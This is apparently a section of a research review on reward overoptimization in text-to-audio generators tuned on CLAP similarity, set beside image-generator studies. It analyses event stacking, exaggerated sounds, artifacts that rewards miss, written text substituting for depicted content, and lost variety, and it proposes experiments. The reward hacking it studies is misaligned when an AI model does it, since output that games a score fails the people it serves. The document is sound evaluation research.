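The toy model of CLAP predicts that training on the score makes generators stack events and exaggerate the named sounds. A direct test of the first prediction would measure how much the sounds overlap in clips for prompts that specify an order, before and after training on CLAP. A test of the second would compare each named sound's loudness and duration with the rest of the clip. *RiTTA* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark and metrics for the relations between sounds, which could help with the first test. However, most published evidence about CLAP-tuned generators is indirect, and the most suggestive numbers come from a score that was not designed to detect either fault.

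### Production complexity

The Audiobox production complexity (PC) score should rise with the number of components in a clip. Li and colleagues computed it for ten generators or generator versions on the 1,500 TTA-Bench prompts they used to test Resonate. The table shows eight of the ten.

| Generator | PC | PQ | AQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tango | 3.360 | 5.954 | 0.599 |
| Tango 2 | 3.800 | 5.895 | 0.702 |
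| TangoFlux | 3.673 | 5.782 | 0.677 |
| EzAudio | 3.663 | 5.719 | 0.709 |
| GenAU | 3.584 | 5.802 | 0.646 |
| MeanAudio | 2.995 | 5.743 | 0.729 |
| Resonate before GRPO | 3.002 | 5.923 | 0.651 |
| Resonate after GRPO | 3.232 | 6.064 | 0.737 |

Tango 2 has the highest complexity of all ten, and TangoFlux, also tuned with CLAP, comes second. Tango 2 scores slightly lower than Tango on production quality (PQ). Event stacking could produce this pattern, since a clip is likely to sound more complex when all its sounds play at once.

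But a clip can also become more complex by following the prompt better. The prompts name one to five sounds, and a generator that used to leave some out would make more complex clips by including them. This probably explains part of the increase, since the AQAScore, which estimates whether the requested sounds are present, rose from 0.599 for Tango to 0.702 for Tango 2.

Including more of the requested sounds may not fully explain Tango 2's higher complexity. MeanAudio has a higher AQAScore than Tango 2 but a much lower PC, so a generator can apparently include the requested sounds without scoring high on PC. Resonate's audio language model reward raised AQAScore by 0.086 and PC by 0.230. Tango 2 gained only slightly more in AQAScore (0.103), but its PC rose by 0.440, nearly twice as much. The extra complexity could come from stacking, or from differences between the generators and training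 methods that are unrelated to CLAP.

EzAudio and GenAU have almost the same complexity as TangoFlux. Li and colleagues don't describe how EzAudio and GenAU were trained, so they are useful as untuned comparisons only if their developers didn't use CLAP to tune them or select their training data. TangoFlux's score is hard to interpret because the comparison leaves out TangoFlux-base. Tango and Tango 2 are therefore the only pair in the table that shows a generator before and after tuning with CLAP.

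### What listeners heard

For *TTA-Bench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also asked people to rate complexity. They recruited three raters from music schools, whom they call experts, and ten general listeners. Three people from each group rated each clip from 1 to 10. The table compares Tango with Tango 2 on the benchmark's ordinary prompts and on 300 unusual ones, which combine rare sounds into implausible scenes.

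| Measure | Ordinary prompts | Unusual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic complexity (PC) | 3.39 → 3.84 | 3.53 → 4.28 |
| Complexity, general listeners | 4.20 → 4.14 | 3.26 → 3.17 |
| Complexity, experts | 3.24 → 3.15 | 2.64 → 3.11 |
| Match with the text, general listeners | 5.81 → 5.94 | 4.73 → 5.39 |
| Match with the text, experts | 6.81 → 7.59 | 6.94 → 7.56 |
| Quality, general listeners | 6.00 → 6.01 | 4.88 → 4.89 |
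| Quality, experts | 6.49 → 6.63 | 5.85 → 6.27 |

On ordinary prompts, neither group found Tango 2 more complex than Tango, although the automatic score rose by 0.45. On unusual prompts, only the experts heard an increase. Neither group rated Tango 2's quality lower on either set of prompts, so the small drop in predicted quality doesn't seem to reflect anything listeners disliked.

Across the ten systems in the benchmark, the automatic complexity score has a correlation of 0.71 with experts' average complexity ratings for ordinary prompts and 0.69 for unusual ones. Its correlation with general listeners' average ratings is lower, at 0.54 for ordinary prompts and about zero for unusual ones. Meta's MAGNeT, for example, has the second-highest automatic complexity on ordinary prompts (3.61), but general listeners gave it the second-lowest complexity rating (3.03) and the lowest quality rating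 (4.06). Wang and colleagues list licensed recordings and no preference pairs in its training data, so high automatic complexity can occur without preference tuning.

The complexity ratings, too, are limited as a test for stacking, because they should reveal added sounds better than bad timing. Raters were told to score clips with fewer than three distinct elements from 1 to 5 and clips with more than three from 6 to 10, so a clip with a dog and a car belongs in the lower half whether the two sounds overlap or occur one after the other.

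The ratings for the match with the text are more informative about timing. Under the instructions, clips score 9 or 10 only if their sounds follow the described sequence exactly, 7 or 8 if they are mostly right but have some elements out of order, and 5 or 6 if they include a few sounds the text doesn't mention. Both groups rated Tango 2 higher than Tango on this scale, with gains of 0.78 and 0.62 among the experts. A large increase in stacking or unrequested sounds should have lowered these ratings, but the benefit of including more of the requested sounds could hide a smaller increase.

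This agrees with Tango 2's results on AudioTime, where its errors in order, duration and number of occurrences hardly changed. Tango 2 may stack sounds somewhat more than Tango does, but the evidence doesn't support a large effect.

### Are the named sounds more prominent?

Prompts that name a single sound can help reveal exaggeration, because the generator can't raise its CLAP score by adding a second requested sound. Making the named sound louder, longer or more typical should be one of the main ways left. In Majumder and colleagues' tests, Tango 2's CLAP score was 0.01 higher than Tango's for single-event prompts and 0.03 higher for prompts with several events. The larger gain came on prompts where Tango could leave out a requested sound, which suggests that Tango 2 learned to include missing sounds more than it learned to exaggerate.

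Two other parts of TTA-Bench do suggest that Tango 2 makes the requested sounds easier to recognise, although Wang and colleagues designed them for other purposes. One tests for gender bias, using 300 prompts about people whose gender the text doesn't mention. Commercial gender-identification software found no recognisable gender in 12.3% of Tango's clips but only 5.7% of Tango 2's, the lowest share of the ten systems. The human sounds in Tango 2's clips were apparently clearer or present more often.

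To test for harmful output, Wang and colleagues used 300 prompts for disturbing sounds such as screams, and annotators judged whether each clip was "toxic". The share of toxic clips rose from 85% for Tango to 95% for Tango 2, the highest of the ten models. With 300 clips per model, that difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For prompts about illegal activity, the share rose from 75% to 97%.

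Both results would be expected if tuning had made named sounds more prominent, but also if it had only made the generator follow its prompts more often, since a clip without the requested scream is less likely to count as disturbing. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare how loud and how long the scream is in clips from both generators that contain it.

Exaggeration could also have a cause other than CLAP. *T2A-Feedback* proposes one while discussing why preference tuning often makes the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) worse. Most generators use classifier-free guidance, which makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt c and one without it (∅), and amplifies the difference:

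$$\hat u=u(\varnothing)+w\,\big[u(c)-u(\varnothing)\big]$$

When w is 1, the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and when w is 3, the generator moves three times as far from its promptless prediction. Stronger guidance tends to produce more vivid samples, which people often prefer even though they are less like the real recordings. *T2A-Feedback* suggests that a similar effect may explain the worse FAD of preference-tuned models, but doesn't test this.

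Guidance alone can't explain the differences between Tango and Tango 2, because Majumder and colleagues and Wang and colleagues all used w = 3 for both generators. Guidance matters more in comparisons with TangoFlux, for which Hung and colleagues used w = 4.5. If the sounds named in the prompt seem exaggerated in TangoFlux's output, the higher guidance setting could be partly responsible.

### Checking each sound separately

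A single CLAP score for a whole clip can't show which sound is missing or misplaced. *T2A-Feedback* replaces it with three separate scores for the presence of the sounds, their order and the audio quality.

**The event occurrence score** uses a language model to divide the prompt into separate events. A source separation model then extracts one track from the clip for each event, and CLAP compares each track a_i with its own description e_i. The score is the lowest of these similarities:

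$$\text{EOS}=\min_i\,\cos\big(f_a(a_i),\,f_t(e_i)\big)$$

For example, if the dog track scores 0.5 and the car track scores 0.1, the clip gets 0.1. Making the dog more prominent won't raise the clip's score while the car track scores lower. If the whole clip gets a single CLAP score instead, a strong match for one sound can make up for a weak match for another.

**The event sequence score** uses the same tracks. It scales the volume of each track to run from 0 to 1 and counts the sound as active while the volume is above 0.3. It then compares the order in which the sounds start with the order in the prompt, using Kendall's τ:

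$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of events, C is the number of pairs in the right order, and D is the number in the wrong order. The denominator counts each pair twice, once in each direction, so C and D must too. If a clip has three sounds and the last two are swapped, four of the six directed pairs are right and two are wrong, which gives 0.33. A perfect order gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

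**The acoustic and harmonic quality score** comes from a small predictor that takes CLAP's audio vector as input. Three annotators rated clips from 1 to 4, and the predictor was trained on about 2,000 clips on which they agreed.

These scores could still miss both faults. The order depends on when sounds start, so a clip could get a perfect sequence score if the dog starts half a second before the car and both continue to the end. Scaling each track's volume separately removes information about the sounds' relative loudness. The occurrence score checks only the sounds in the prompt, so it doesn't directly penalize extra ones. An overcrowded clip might get a lower quality score, depending on how the annotators rated such clips.

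### How well the separate scores work

*T2A-Feedback* tested its occurrence score by adding a random event to each true caption and checking whether the original still scored higher. On AudioCaps, the original scored higher 90.9% of the time with the occurrence score and 77.5% with CLAP. On Clotho, it did so 90.4% and 86.4% of the time, respectively.

This test favours a score based on the minimum, because adding an event to the list can't raise the lowest similarity if the other tracks stay the same. The false caption can at best tie. Averaging the similarities doesn't have this advantage, but the developers tried it too and still reached 89.3% on AudioCaps, so most of the gain seems to come from checking the events separately.

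The sequence score is less reliable. It was higher for the true caption than for a reversed one in 79.1% of recordings with two sounds, while CLAP's score was higher in 49.6%, about chance. With three sounds, the figures were 57.6% for the sequence score and 53.7% for CLAP. On 100 generated clips, the sequence score had a correlation of 0.52 with people's judgments of order, compared with 0.30 for an earlier method that detects sounds without separating them first.

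The quality score correlated with human labels at 0.786 on 100 new clips. Versions built on two audio encoders trained without text did worse, at 0.61 and 0.52. CLAP's audio vectors evidently contain information about quality, even though their similarity to a prompt barely reflects it. But two of the three scores now depend on CLAP, so a generator trained on them could still exploit weaknesses in CLAP's audio encoder.

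### What training on the separate scores changed

The developers used these scores to build a dataset with six clips per prompt, two each from Make-An-Audio 2, AudioLDM 2 and Tango 2, ranked by a combination of the three scores. They tuned Make-An-Audio 2 on this dataset and compared the result with tuning on Audio-alpaca, the CLAP-filtered pairs used to tune Tango 2. They tried both DPO and RAFT, a simpler method that only imitates the best clips. These are the results on AudioCaps.

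| Training | FAD | CLAP score (%) | Occurrence | Sequence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.82 | 69.97 | 42.05 | 0.53 | 2.33 |
| Audio-alpaca, RAFT | 1.93 | 72.23 | 44.85 | 0.53 | 2.45 |
| Audio-alpaca, DPO | 3.20 | 72.36 | 44.42 | 0.55 | 2.14 |
| T2A-Feedback, RAFT | 2.29 | 73.10 | 45.53 | 0.51 | 2.50 |
| T2A-Feedback, DPO | 2.64 | 74.00 | 49.58 | 0.57 | 2.57 |

With DPO, the separate scores produced better results than Audio-alpaca on every measure in the table, including the CLAP score. The occurrence score rose by 7.5 points, compared with 2.4 for Audio-alpaca, and predicted quality rose, whereas it fell with Audio-alpaca. But the comparison favours the new dataset because its training clips were selected using the same three scores. The new dataset is also much larger, so one pass through it would involve more training.

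Training on Audio-alpaca lowered predicted quality with DPO but raised it with RAFT. If the preferred clips had been poor, imitating them with RAFT should have lowered quality too. The decline may therefore come from how DPO moves the generator away from losing clips, not from CLAP's choice of winners.

The developers also tested the tuned generators on 100 story-like prompts, which average 55 words and 4.2 events. Two people compared each tuned generator with the original. They preferred the version trained with DPO on the separate scores in 68% of comparisons for the presence of sounds, 62% for order and 68% for quality. The figures for the version tuned on Audio-alpaca were 65%, 64% and 59%.

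With at most 200 judgments per question, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.4 points. We therefore can't distinguish the two datasets on presence or order, and the difference in quality could still be chance. The 64% for order is the most relevant result for stacking. People thought the generator tuned on CLAP-filtered pairs ordered its sounds better than the original did, on prompts where stacking should have been easy to hear. Audio-alpaca's pairs with wrong timing may have helped, so a reward based only on the CLAP score could do worse.

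### An experiment that could settle the question

A first step that requires no training would be to measure whether CLAP rewards these faults. A researcher could mix isolated recordings of a dog and a car so that they play one after the other, partly overlap, or both play throughout. Scoring each mixture against "a dog barks, then a car passes" would show whether stacking raises the score. Raising the bark in steps of 3 decibels, or repeating it, would test exaggeration in the same way. If the faulty mixtures don't score higher, the toy model is wrong about them, and training on CLAP rewards should do little to encourage them.

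The main experiment would use GRPO to train one base generator, such as TangoFlux-base, with CLAP similarity as the reward. The researcher would save the generator after, say, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps, and repeat the training with several random seeds. Li and colleagues' results improved up to 1,000 steps, where they stopped, so the later versions would show what happens with further training.

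Two controls are necessary. One is a generator given the same number of GRPO updates with random rewards, which would reveal changes caused by the training procedure itself. The other is the base generator fine-tuned on its own clips, chosen at random instead of by CLAP, which would show how much of any change comes from ordinary fine-tuning. The Tango 2 study left that question open. All versions should use the same guidance strength, and testing the base generator at several strengths would show how much exaggeration guidance alone can cause.

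The prompts should make the faults unambiguous:

- A single occurrence, such as "a dog barks once in a quiet room", where repetition is wrong.
- An explicit order, such as "a dog barks, then a car passes", where a long overlap is wrong.
- The same sounds at the same time, where overlap is right.
- A quiet sound, such as "a dog barks faintly in the distance", where prominence is wrong.

*Aurelius* could supply many such prompts, since it provides 110 categories of sound and 100 relations that researchers can combine freely. If T₁ and T₂ are the stretches of time in which two sounds are audible, and L is loudness in decibels, overlap and prominence can be defined as

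$$O=\frac{|T_1\cap T_2|}{\min(|T_1|,|T_2|)},\qquad P_i=L_i-L_{\text{rest}}.$$

If the dog barks from 0 to 4 seconds and the car passes from 3 to 10, they overlap for one second and O is 0.25. If both play throughout, O is 1. The researcher should calculate overlap only for clips that contain both sounds, and preferably for prompts where the base generator almost always includes both. Otherwise, a generator that has only stopped leaving sounds out would change which clips enter the average.

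Detecting the sounds is the hardest part to automate. *Audio-Oscar* (2026) asks an audio model about each required event and instructs it not to accept an event just because the caption mentions it. This can find missing sounds, but finding extra ones requires asking about events that should be absent, and audio models often get these questions wrong. In *SpotSound* (2026), Audio Flamingo 3 correctly rejected absent sounds 95.0% of the time on one benchmark, while Qwen2-Audio did so 78.0% of the time. Even at 95%, asking about ten absent sounds would produce at least one false detection in about 40% of clips (1 − 0.95¹⁰), if the errors are independent. The detector therefore needs testing on mixtures with known contents and timing, and it should not be built on CLAP.

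The final check would be a listening test, with all clips set to the same overall loudness because people may prefer a clip just for being louder. Matching the loudness doesn't change the balance within a clip, so an exaggerated bark would still stand out against its background. Besides giving general ratings, listeners should say whether the sounds overlap when the prompt asks for a sequence, whether a sound repeats too often or is too prominent, and how natural the clip is. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in stacked clips from 20% to 30% at the 5% significance level would require about 290 clips per version, several times more than the listening tests for Tango 2 or TangoFlux used.

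If CLAP causes stacking, sounds generated from ordered prompts should overlap more as training continues, and the increase should be larger than in either control. If it causes exaggeration, prominence and repetition should rise in the same way on the single-event and quiet prompts. Either result would count as reward overoptimization only if listeners' ratings also leveled off or fell. If listeners prefer the louder barks, the generator has moved away from the prompt without making the audio worse for them.

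## How do these failures compare with those of image generators trained on CLIP?

CLIP is the image model that CLAP is modeled on. It has one encoder for images and one for captions, and the two learn to give matching pairs similar vectors. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a caption's vector. Developers still use it as a training reward for image generators, for example in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026).

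Researchers have reported faults in images optimised for automatic rewards since 2021, and their results suggest what to look for in audio. But few of them trained a generator on the plain CLIP score. Many used PickScore or HPS, which are CLIP models fine-tuned on people's choices between images. Others used an object detector, a text-recognition program, or a vision-language model. Most of the image failures therefore show what can go wrong with automatic rewards in general, and only some concern a similarity score like CLAP's.

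### Raising the CLIP score directly

The oldest evidence comes from methods that adjust a single image to raise its CLIP score without training a generator, much as FxSearcher does with audio effects. *CLIPDraw* (2021) adjusts the curves of a drawing until CLIP scores it as a close match for the text. Its developers warn that an image can match the CLIP objective very closely and still look "messy and ugly to a human". They also found it hard to control details such as which side of the picture a sailboat is on.

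*GLIDE* (2021) compared two ways of steering a diffusion model as it forms an image: CLIP guidance, which pushes the image towards a higher CLIP score, and classifier-free guidance, which doesn't use CLIP. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more for a given FID, the image version of the Fréchet distance. People nevertheless judged the images from classifier-free guidance to be better and closer to the prompt. The developers suspect that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples, which are images that score well because of quirks in the CLIP model.

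FxSearcher found the same pattern in audio, where an unguarded search raised the CLAP score while listeners' ratings of the match with the text fell. This is the clearest agreement between the image and audio results because people in both cases judged what the score is supposed to measure, although neither result involves a trained generator.

*FASTER* (2026) gives a newer example from image editing, where the request was to add sunglasses to a picture. Optimising the CLIP score raised it from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A different objective produced visible sunglasses with a CLIP score of only 0.271.

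Training on the CLIP score has a better record. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) used GRPO with a CLIP reward and found notable improvements in counting and in giving each object the right attributes, although CLIP is weak at both. The paper proposes that this works because GRPO only needs the reward to rank the images within a group. If CLIP scores an image with the right number of objects slightly higher than one with the wrong number, GRPO can learn from the difference. In a check with ten counting prompts, CLIP consistently gave higher scores to prompts that stated the correct number, which supports this explanation.

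CLAP might overcome some of its weaknesses in the same way, but only where it already prefers the right clip at least slightly. When captions used "before" and "after", the models that Wu, Nieto and colleagues tested chose the true caption about half the time, so GRPO has no useful preference to amplify. This fits the results for TangoFlux-base, where training on CLAP-ranked pairs helped the generator include more sounds but barely improved their order. None of the CLAP studies described above tested whether CLAP can count sounds, for example by scoring one bark and three barks against "a dog barks once".

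### Online training with and without a KL penalty

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching image generator, with three different rewards. The first uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects, as the GenEval benchmark does. The second compares the writing in the image with the text the prompt asks for. The third is PickScore. Liu and colleagues trained with and without a KL penalty, then measured image quality on a separate set of prompts. In the table, DeQA is a language model's rating of technical quality, and ImageReward predicts human preference.

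| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the rewarded task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Object checks | no | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Object checks | yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Written text | no | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Written text | yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

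Training on object checks without the penalty cut technical quality by almost a third. Adding the penalty prevented almost all of this loss without lowering the task score the generator reached, though training took longer.

This result also bears on whether the KL penalty achieves more than early stopping. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, cited work on language models suggesting that it may not. They trained without the penalty and picked by hand the last version before the images began to deteriorate. In *Flow-GRPO*, early stopping would also have preserved quality, but at a lower reward than with the penalty, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the two methods are not equivalent.

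Resonate used the same group size and formula for the added noise as *Flow-GRPO*, and the same KL weight (0.04) as in the object and text experiments. Its good results with a CLAP reward are therefore expected from the image results, and they don't show that CLAP is safe without the KL penalty. Repeating Resonate's CLAP run without the penalty would test this. Gu and colleagues' study can't answer the question because the strength of their penalty is unknown.

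### Why GRPO's clipping rule may not help

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO's other safeguard, the clipping rule, works poorly in flow-matching models. The rule depends on r, the probability that the updated generator assigns to a denoising step divided by the probability that the previous version assigned to it. Clipping removes the incentive to raise r beyond 1 + ε for steps that led to high-scoring images, and to lower it beyond 1 − ε for steps that led to low-scoring ones.

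A denoising step in these models is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution around a predicted mean. If an update shifts the mean by Δμ, the ratio becomes

$$\log r=-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}},$$

where z is the random noise in that step, σ_t its strength and Δt the length of the step. The second term averages zero, but the first is negative whenever the mean has moved. The ratios therefore tend to lie below 1 and rarely reach the upper limit. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the rule never clipped an update towards a high-scoring image, so nothing restrained the generator from pursuing whatever had scored well.

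GRPO-Guard removes the negative term and rescales the ratios so that one limit suits every denoising step. It also evens out the size of the updates, which had varied about twentyfold between steps. The next table compares training with and without these changes, both without a KL penalty. The gold score is the average of three preference predictors not used in the reward, scaled so that the original generator scores 1.

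| Generator and reward | Rewarded score, ordinary GRPO | Gold score, ordinary GRPO | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, object checks | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, written text | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Flux, object checks | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Flux, written text | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

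GRPO-Guard's reward scores were within 0.2 points of ordinary GRPO's for PickScore and within 0.01 for the other rewards. In four of the five cases, ordinary GRPO raised the reward while the gold score fell below the original generator's. This looks like reward overoptimization, although the gold score is itself automatic. For the object and text rewards, human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images from the two tuned generators and clearly favoured GRPO-Guard for image quality. They didn't compare either with the original generator, so their judgments don't show how much ordinary GRPO had damaged the images.

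An audio generator that uses flow matching and the same clipping rule should have the same problem, because the derivation doesn't depend on what the numbers in the latent represent. This is an inference, because nobody has reported the ratios for a CLAP-trained generator. GRPO-Guard also can't correct the reward, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent hacking caused by the reward model's own limitations.

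### Artifacts that rewards overlook

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one generator, Janus-Pro, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: HPS, an object detector, ORM (a vision-language model tuned to judge how well an image fits its prompt), and HPS combined with the detector. Each reward mainly improved the measures most similar to it. The detector and ORM lowered predicted preference and quality, while HPS lowered object accuracy, and training with it began to collapse after about 1,200 steps.

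Under every reward, the images contained structural artifacts such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether the rewards could detect these artifacts. Each pair had one clean image and one with artifacts for the same prompt.

| Scorer | Accuracy (a tie counts as half) | Pairs where the clean image scored higher | Pairs where the flawed image scored higher | Ties |
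|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| Object detector | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

With 202 pairs, guessing would usually give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57, so HPS is no better than chance at avoiding artifacts. Aesthetic Score, a predictor built on CLIP's image vectors, does slightly worse than chance and might encourage artifacts. The detector and ORM mostly give both images in a pair the same score, so training with them neither encourages nor discourages artifacts. Hong and colleagues did not include the plain CLIP score.

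Their remedy, ArtifactReward, uses a vision-language model to check whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no", calculated as in AQAScore but with the answers exchanged. An automatic search chooses the wording of the question. A language model proposes new wordings based on the images misjudged with the current wording, and the search keeps those that best separate clean images from flawed ones. About 200 labelled images were enough.

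GPT-4o then rated the realism of images from a small and a large version of Janus-Pro after training:

| Training reward | Small model | Small, with ArtifactReward | Large model | Large, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

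In the table, ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. The ordinary rewards reduced it only for the large model, when HPS or the detector was used alone, and the small model became more realistic with all of them. Hong and colleagues also tracked the ArtifactReward score during ordinary training and found no meaningful rise. This shows that training failed to remove artifacts, but not that it created them.

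The two audio studies of CLAP and GRPO may disagree because a weaker generator is still easy to improve, and the difference between the two models fits this explanation.

The method would be easy to copy in audio. Researchers could label a few hundred clips for unwanted overlap, repetition or metallic noise, then use them to tune a question for an audio language model. FxSearcher's penalty for "harsh, distorted" sound is a cruder version of the same idea, and it relies on CLAP to recognise the fault.

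### Missing relations

Image and audio encoders both tend to ignore how the parts of a caption fit together. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark called ARO with more than 50,000 test cases. Each gives a model an image, a true caption and either one or four false captions that change an attribute, a relation or the word order. A false caption for "the dog is on the sofa" might be "the sofa is on the dog". *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes common models' results as usually better than chance but far from satisfactory.

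Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect the same cause as in CLAP, which is that contrastive training lets a model find the right caption without representing composition. They propose training on false captions that are hard to tell from the true ones, as CompA-CLAP and T-CLAP do. There is therefore strong evidence that both kinds of encoder neglect relations.

An automatic reward that measures relations can teach a generator to get them right in images or audio, whereas a similarity score may leave them unchanged. In *Flow-GRPO*, the detector-based reward raised accuracy on the position of objects from 0.24 to 0.99 and on matching attributes to objects from 0.52 to 0.86. The same detector scored these results, but the generator also improved on a second benchmark with different objects and relations. Using an audio language model to check the order of sounds had a similar but smaller effect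 on TangoFlux-base.

### Crowding

The image studies offer little evidence of crowding. Duplicated limbs and overlapping outlines come closest to event stacking, but Hong and colleagues also report that the detector and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the named objects. Wang and colleagues noticed something similar in images at an early stage of denoising. A prompt with a dog and a table produced little more than those two objects, without the surroundings that the original generator would have added.

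The evidence of crowding is weak for both media. In audio, the main sign is Tango 2's higher automatic complexity score, which listeners mostly did not confirm. For images, the evidence points more towards scenes with too little in them. None of these image studies counted unrequested objects before and after training on the plain CLIP score, so they can't show how a similarity reward affects crowding.

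### Exaggerated concepts

Exaggeration is easier to find in images, but it often affects the style of the whole picture, not just the object in the prompt. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. When Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on predicted aesthetic quality, its naturalistic animals became artistic drawings. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks, so the generator seems to have learned the raters' preference for art and applied it everywhere.

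Black and colleagues saw a similar drift with a reward for matching the prompt. They asked for animals doing human activities, such as a dolphin riding a bike, and nearly all the images became more like cartoons or art. They suggest that pictures of animals on bikes may usually be cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that cartoons may be easier for the reward model to recognise. The second explanation is similar to the case of a dog bark that becomes more typical because CLAP recognises typical barks more easily.

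The closest image counterpart to an overly prominent sound comes from the reward for written text. Wang and colleagues found that as training went on, writing took up a growing share of the image until the scene around it had almost disappeared. The reward measured only whether the words were correct, so losing the scene did not lower it.

The audio evidence is that screams and voices in Tango 2's output became easier to recognise, which could also mean that Tango 2 left them out less often. The image evidence is stronger because the change is visible in successive samples from the same generator, although the studies show examples and don't measure how much of each picture the named object fills.

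### Written words and spoken words

Some image generators have learned to write what the prompt asks for instead of drawing it. Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to describe each image, and the reward measured how closely the description agreed with the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator began to add text that loosely resembled the number. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA's descriptions apparently depended more on the writing than on the animals.

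CLIP has a related weakness in that it relies on text that appears in images, probably because of its training data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found writing in about half of the images in LAION-2B, a large public dataset, and about 30% of the words in the captions also appeared in the images. A model can match such pairs by reading the shared words. In the same study, new CLIP models trained on subsets with more of these captions relied more on text and were worse at representing what the images showed.

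The audio equivalent would be a clip in which a voice says "a dog barks" and no dog can be heard. None of the CLAP studies described above scored such a clip, so whether CLAP would reward it is unknown. The effect might be weaker than in CLIP, because a typical caption for a sound clip mentions that a man is speaking but not what he says, which leaves CLAP few examples from which to learn to connect spoken words with written ones. It could still have learned the connection if some of its training captions include the speakers' words.

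Audio language models seem more at risk because they understand speech. If a clip contains a voice saying "a dog is barking", the model might answer yes when asked whether the clip contains a barking dog. The reward in *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* also resembles the one that Black and colleagues used, since it relies on a model's description of the clip. This risk is a guess by analogy, and the generator would have to produce speech that the reward model can understand, though the turtles show that a garbled version may be enough.

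A researcher could test for this without training a model by scoring three clips against each of a few hundred prompts: a real recording of the sound, a synthetic voice reading the prompt, and the same voice reading a different prompt. If the voice scores higher when it reads the matching prompt, the reward model responds to spoken words. If it also scores higher than the real recording, a generator could increase its reward by speaking the prompt instead of producing the sound.

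### Lost variety

Loss of variety is the most similar failure between trained audio and image generators. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore without a KL penalty, the images converged on one style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical results. Wang and colleagues also found that faces looked almost alike across seeds, while body proportions became distorted. Both groups show this in sample images but do not measure diversity.

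*DRAGON* reports that training a music generator on the CLAP score lowered its diversity score by 22%, even though the method keeps comparing the tuned generator with the original. For sound effects, the studies of Tango 2, TangoFlux and Resonate don't report how much clips generated from the same prompt differ.

Predicted quality rose while variety fell in both images and audio. PickScore training raised the gold score to 1.16, and the CLAP-trained music generator scored higher on predicted aesthetics. The image score may have risen partly because the scorers are similar: PickScore and one of the three gold predictors are both CLIP models tuned on human preferences.

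### What could make the two media differ

None of these studies trained an image generator and an audio generator in the same way to compare their failures, so the following explanations are inferences from how sounds and pictures work.

**A second sound can start without interrupting the first, but an opaque object covers whatever is behind it.** This difference might affect how generators raise a similarity reward. In the toy model of CLAP, an image made up of equal parts dog, cat and background would score 0.82 for "a dog and a cat". To reach 0.94, the dog and the cat must each grow to 40% of the picture while the background shrinks to 20%. In a recording, two sounds that took turns can reach the same score by playing together throughout, with the background unchanged. The reward might therefore favour close-ups in images and overlap in audio. The simpler, object-centred pictures in the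 image studies fit this prediction, though they came from other rewards. Sounds can also obscure each other to some extent, because a loud sound can mask a quiet one.

**Order matters more in audio.** The nearest equivalent in a still image is position, which many prompts don't specify. A prompt for a sound scene often describes a sequence, so a reward that ignores order could do more harm in audio. Position is also easier to check, since an object detector returns the location of everything it finds. The low accuracy of audio models on clips with three or four sounds suggests that it is harder to detect when each of several overlapping sounds starts and stops.

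**Artifacts are easier to see than to hear.** A viewer can compare two pictures side by side for as long as necessary, while a listener hears a clip once and has to remember it while hearing the next. Many image artifacts also break a fixed rule, such as that dogs have four legs. But a dog can bark any number of times unless the prompt specifies how many, so a repeated bark may sound natural. Small listening tests may therefore miss faults that would be obvious in images.

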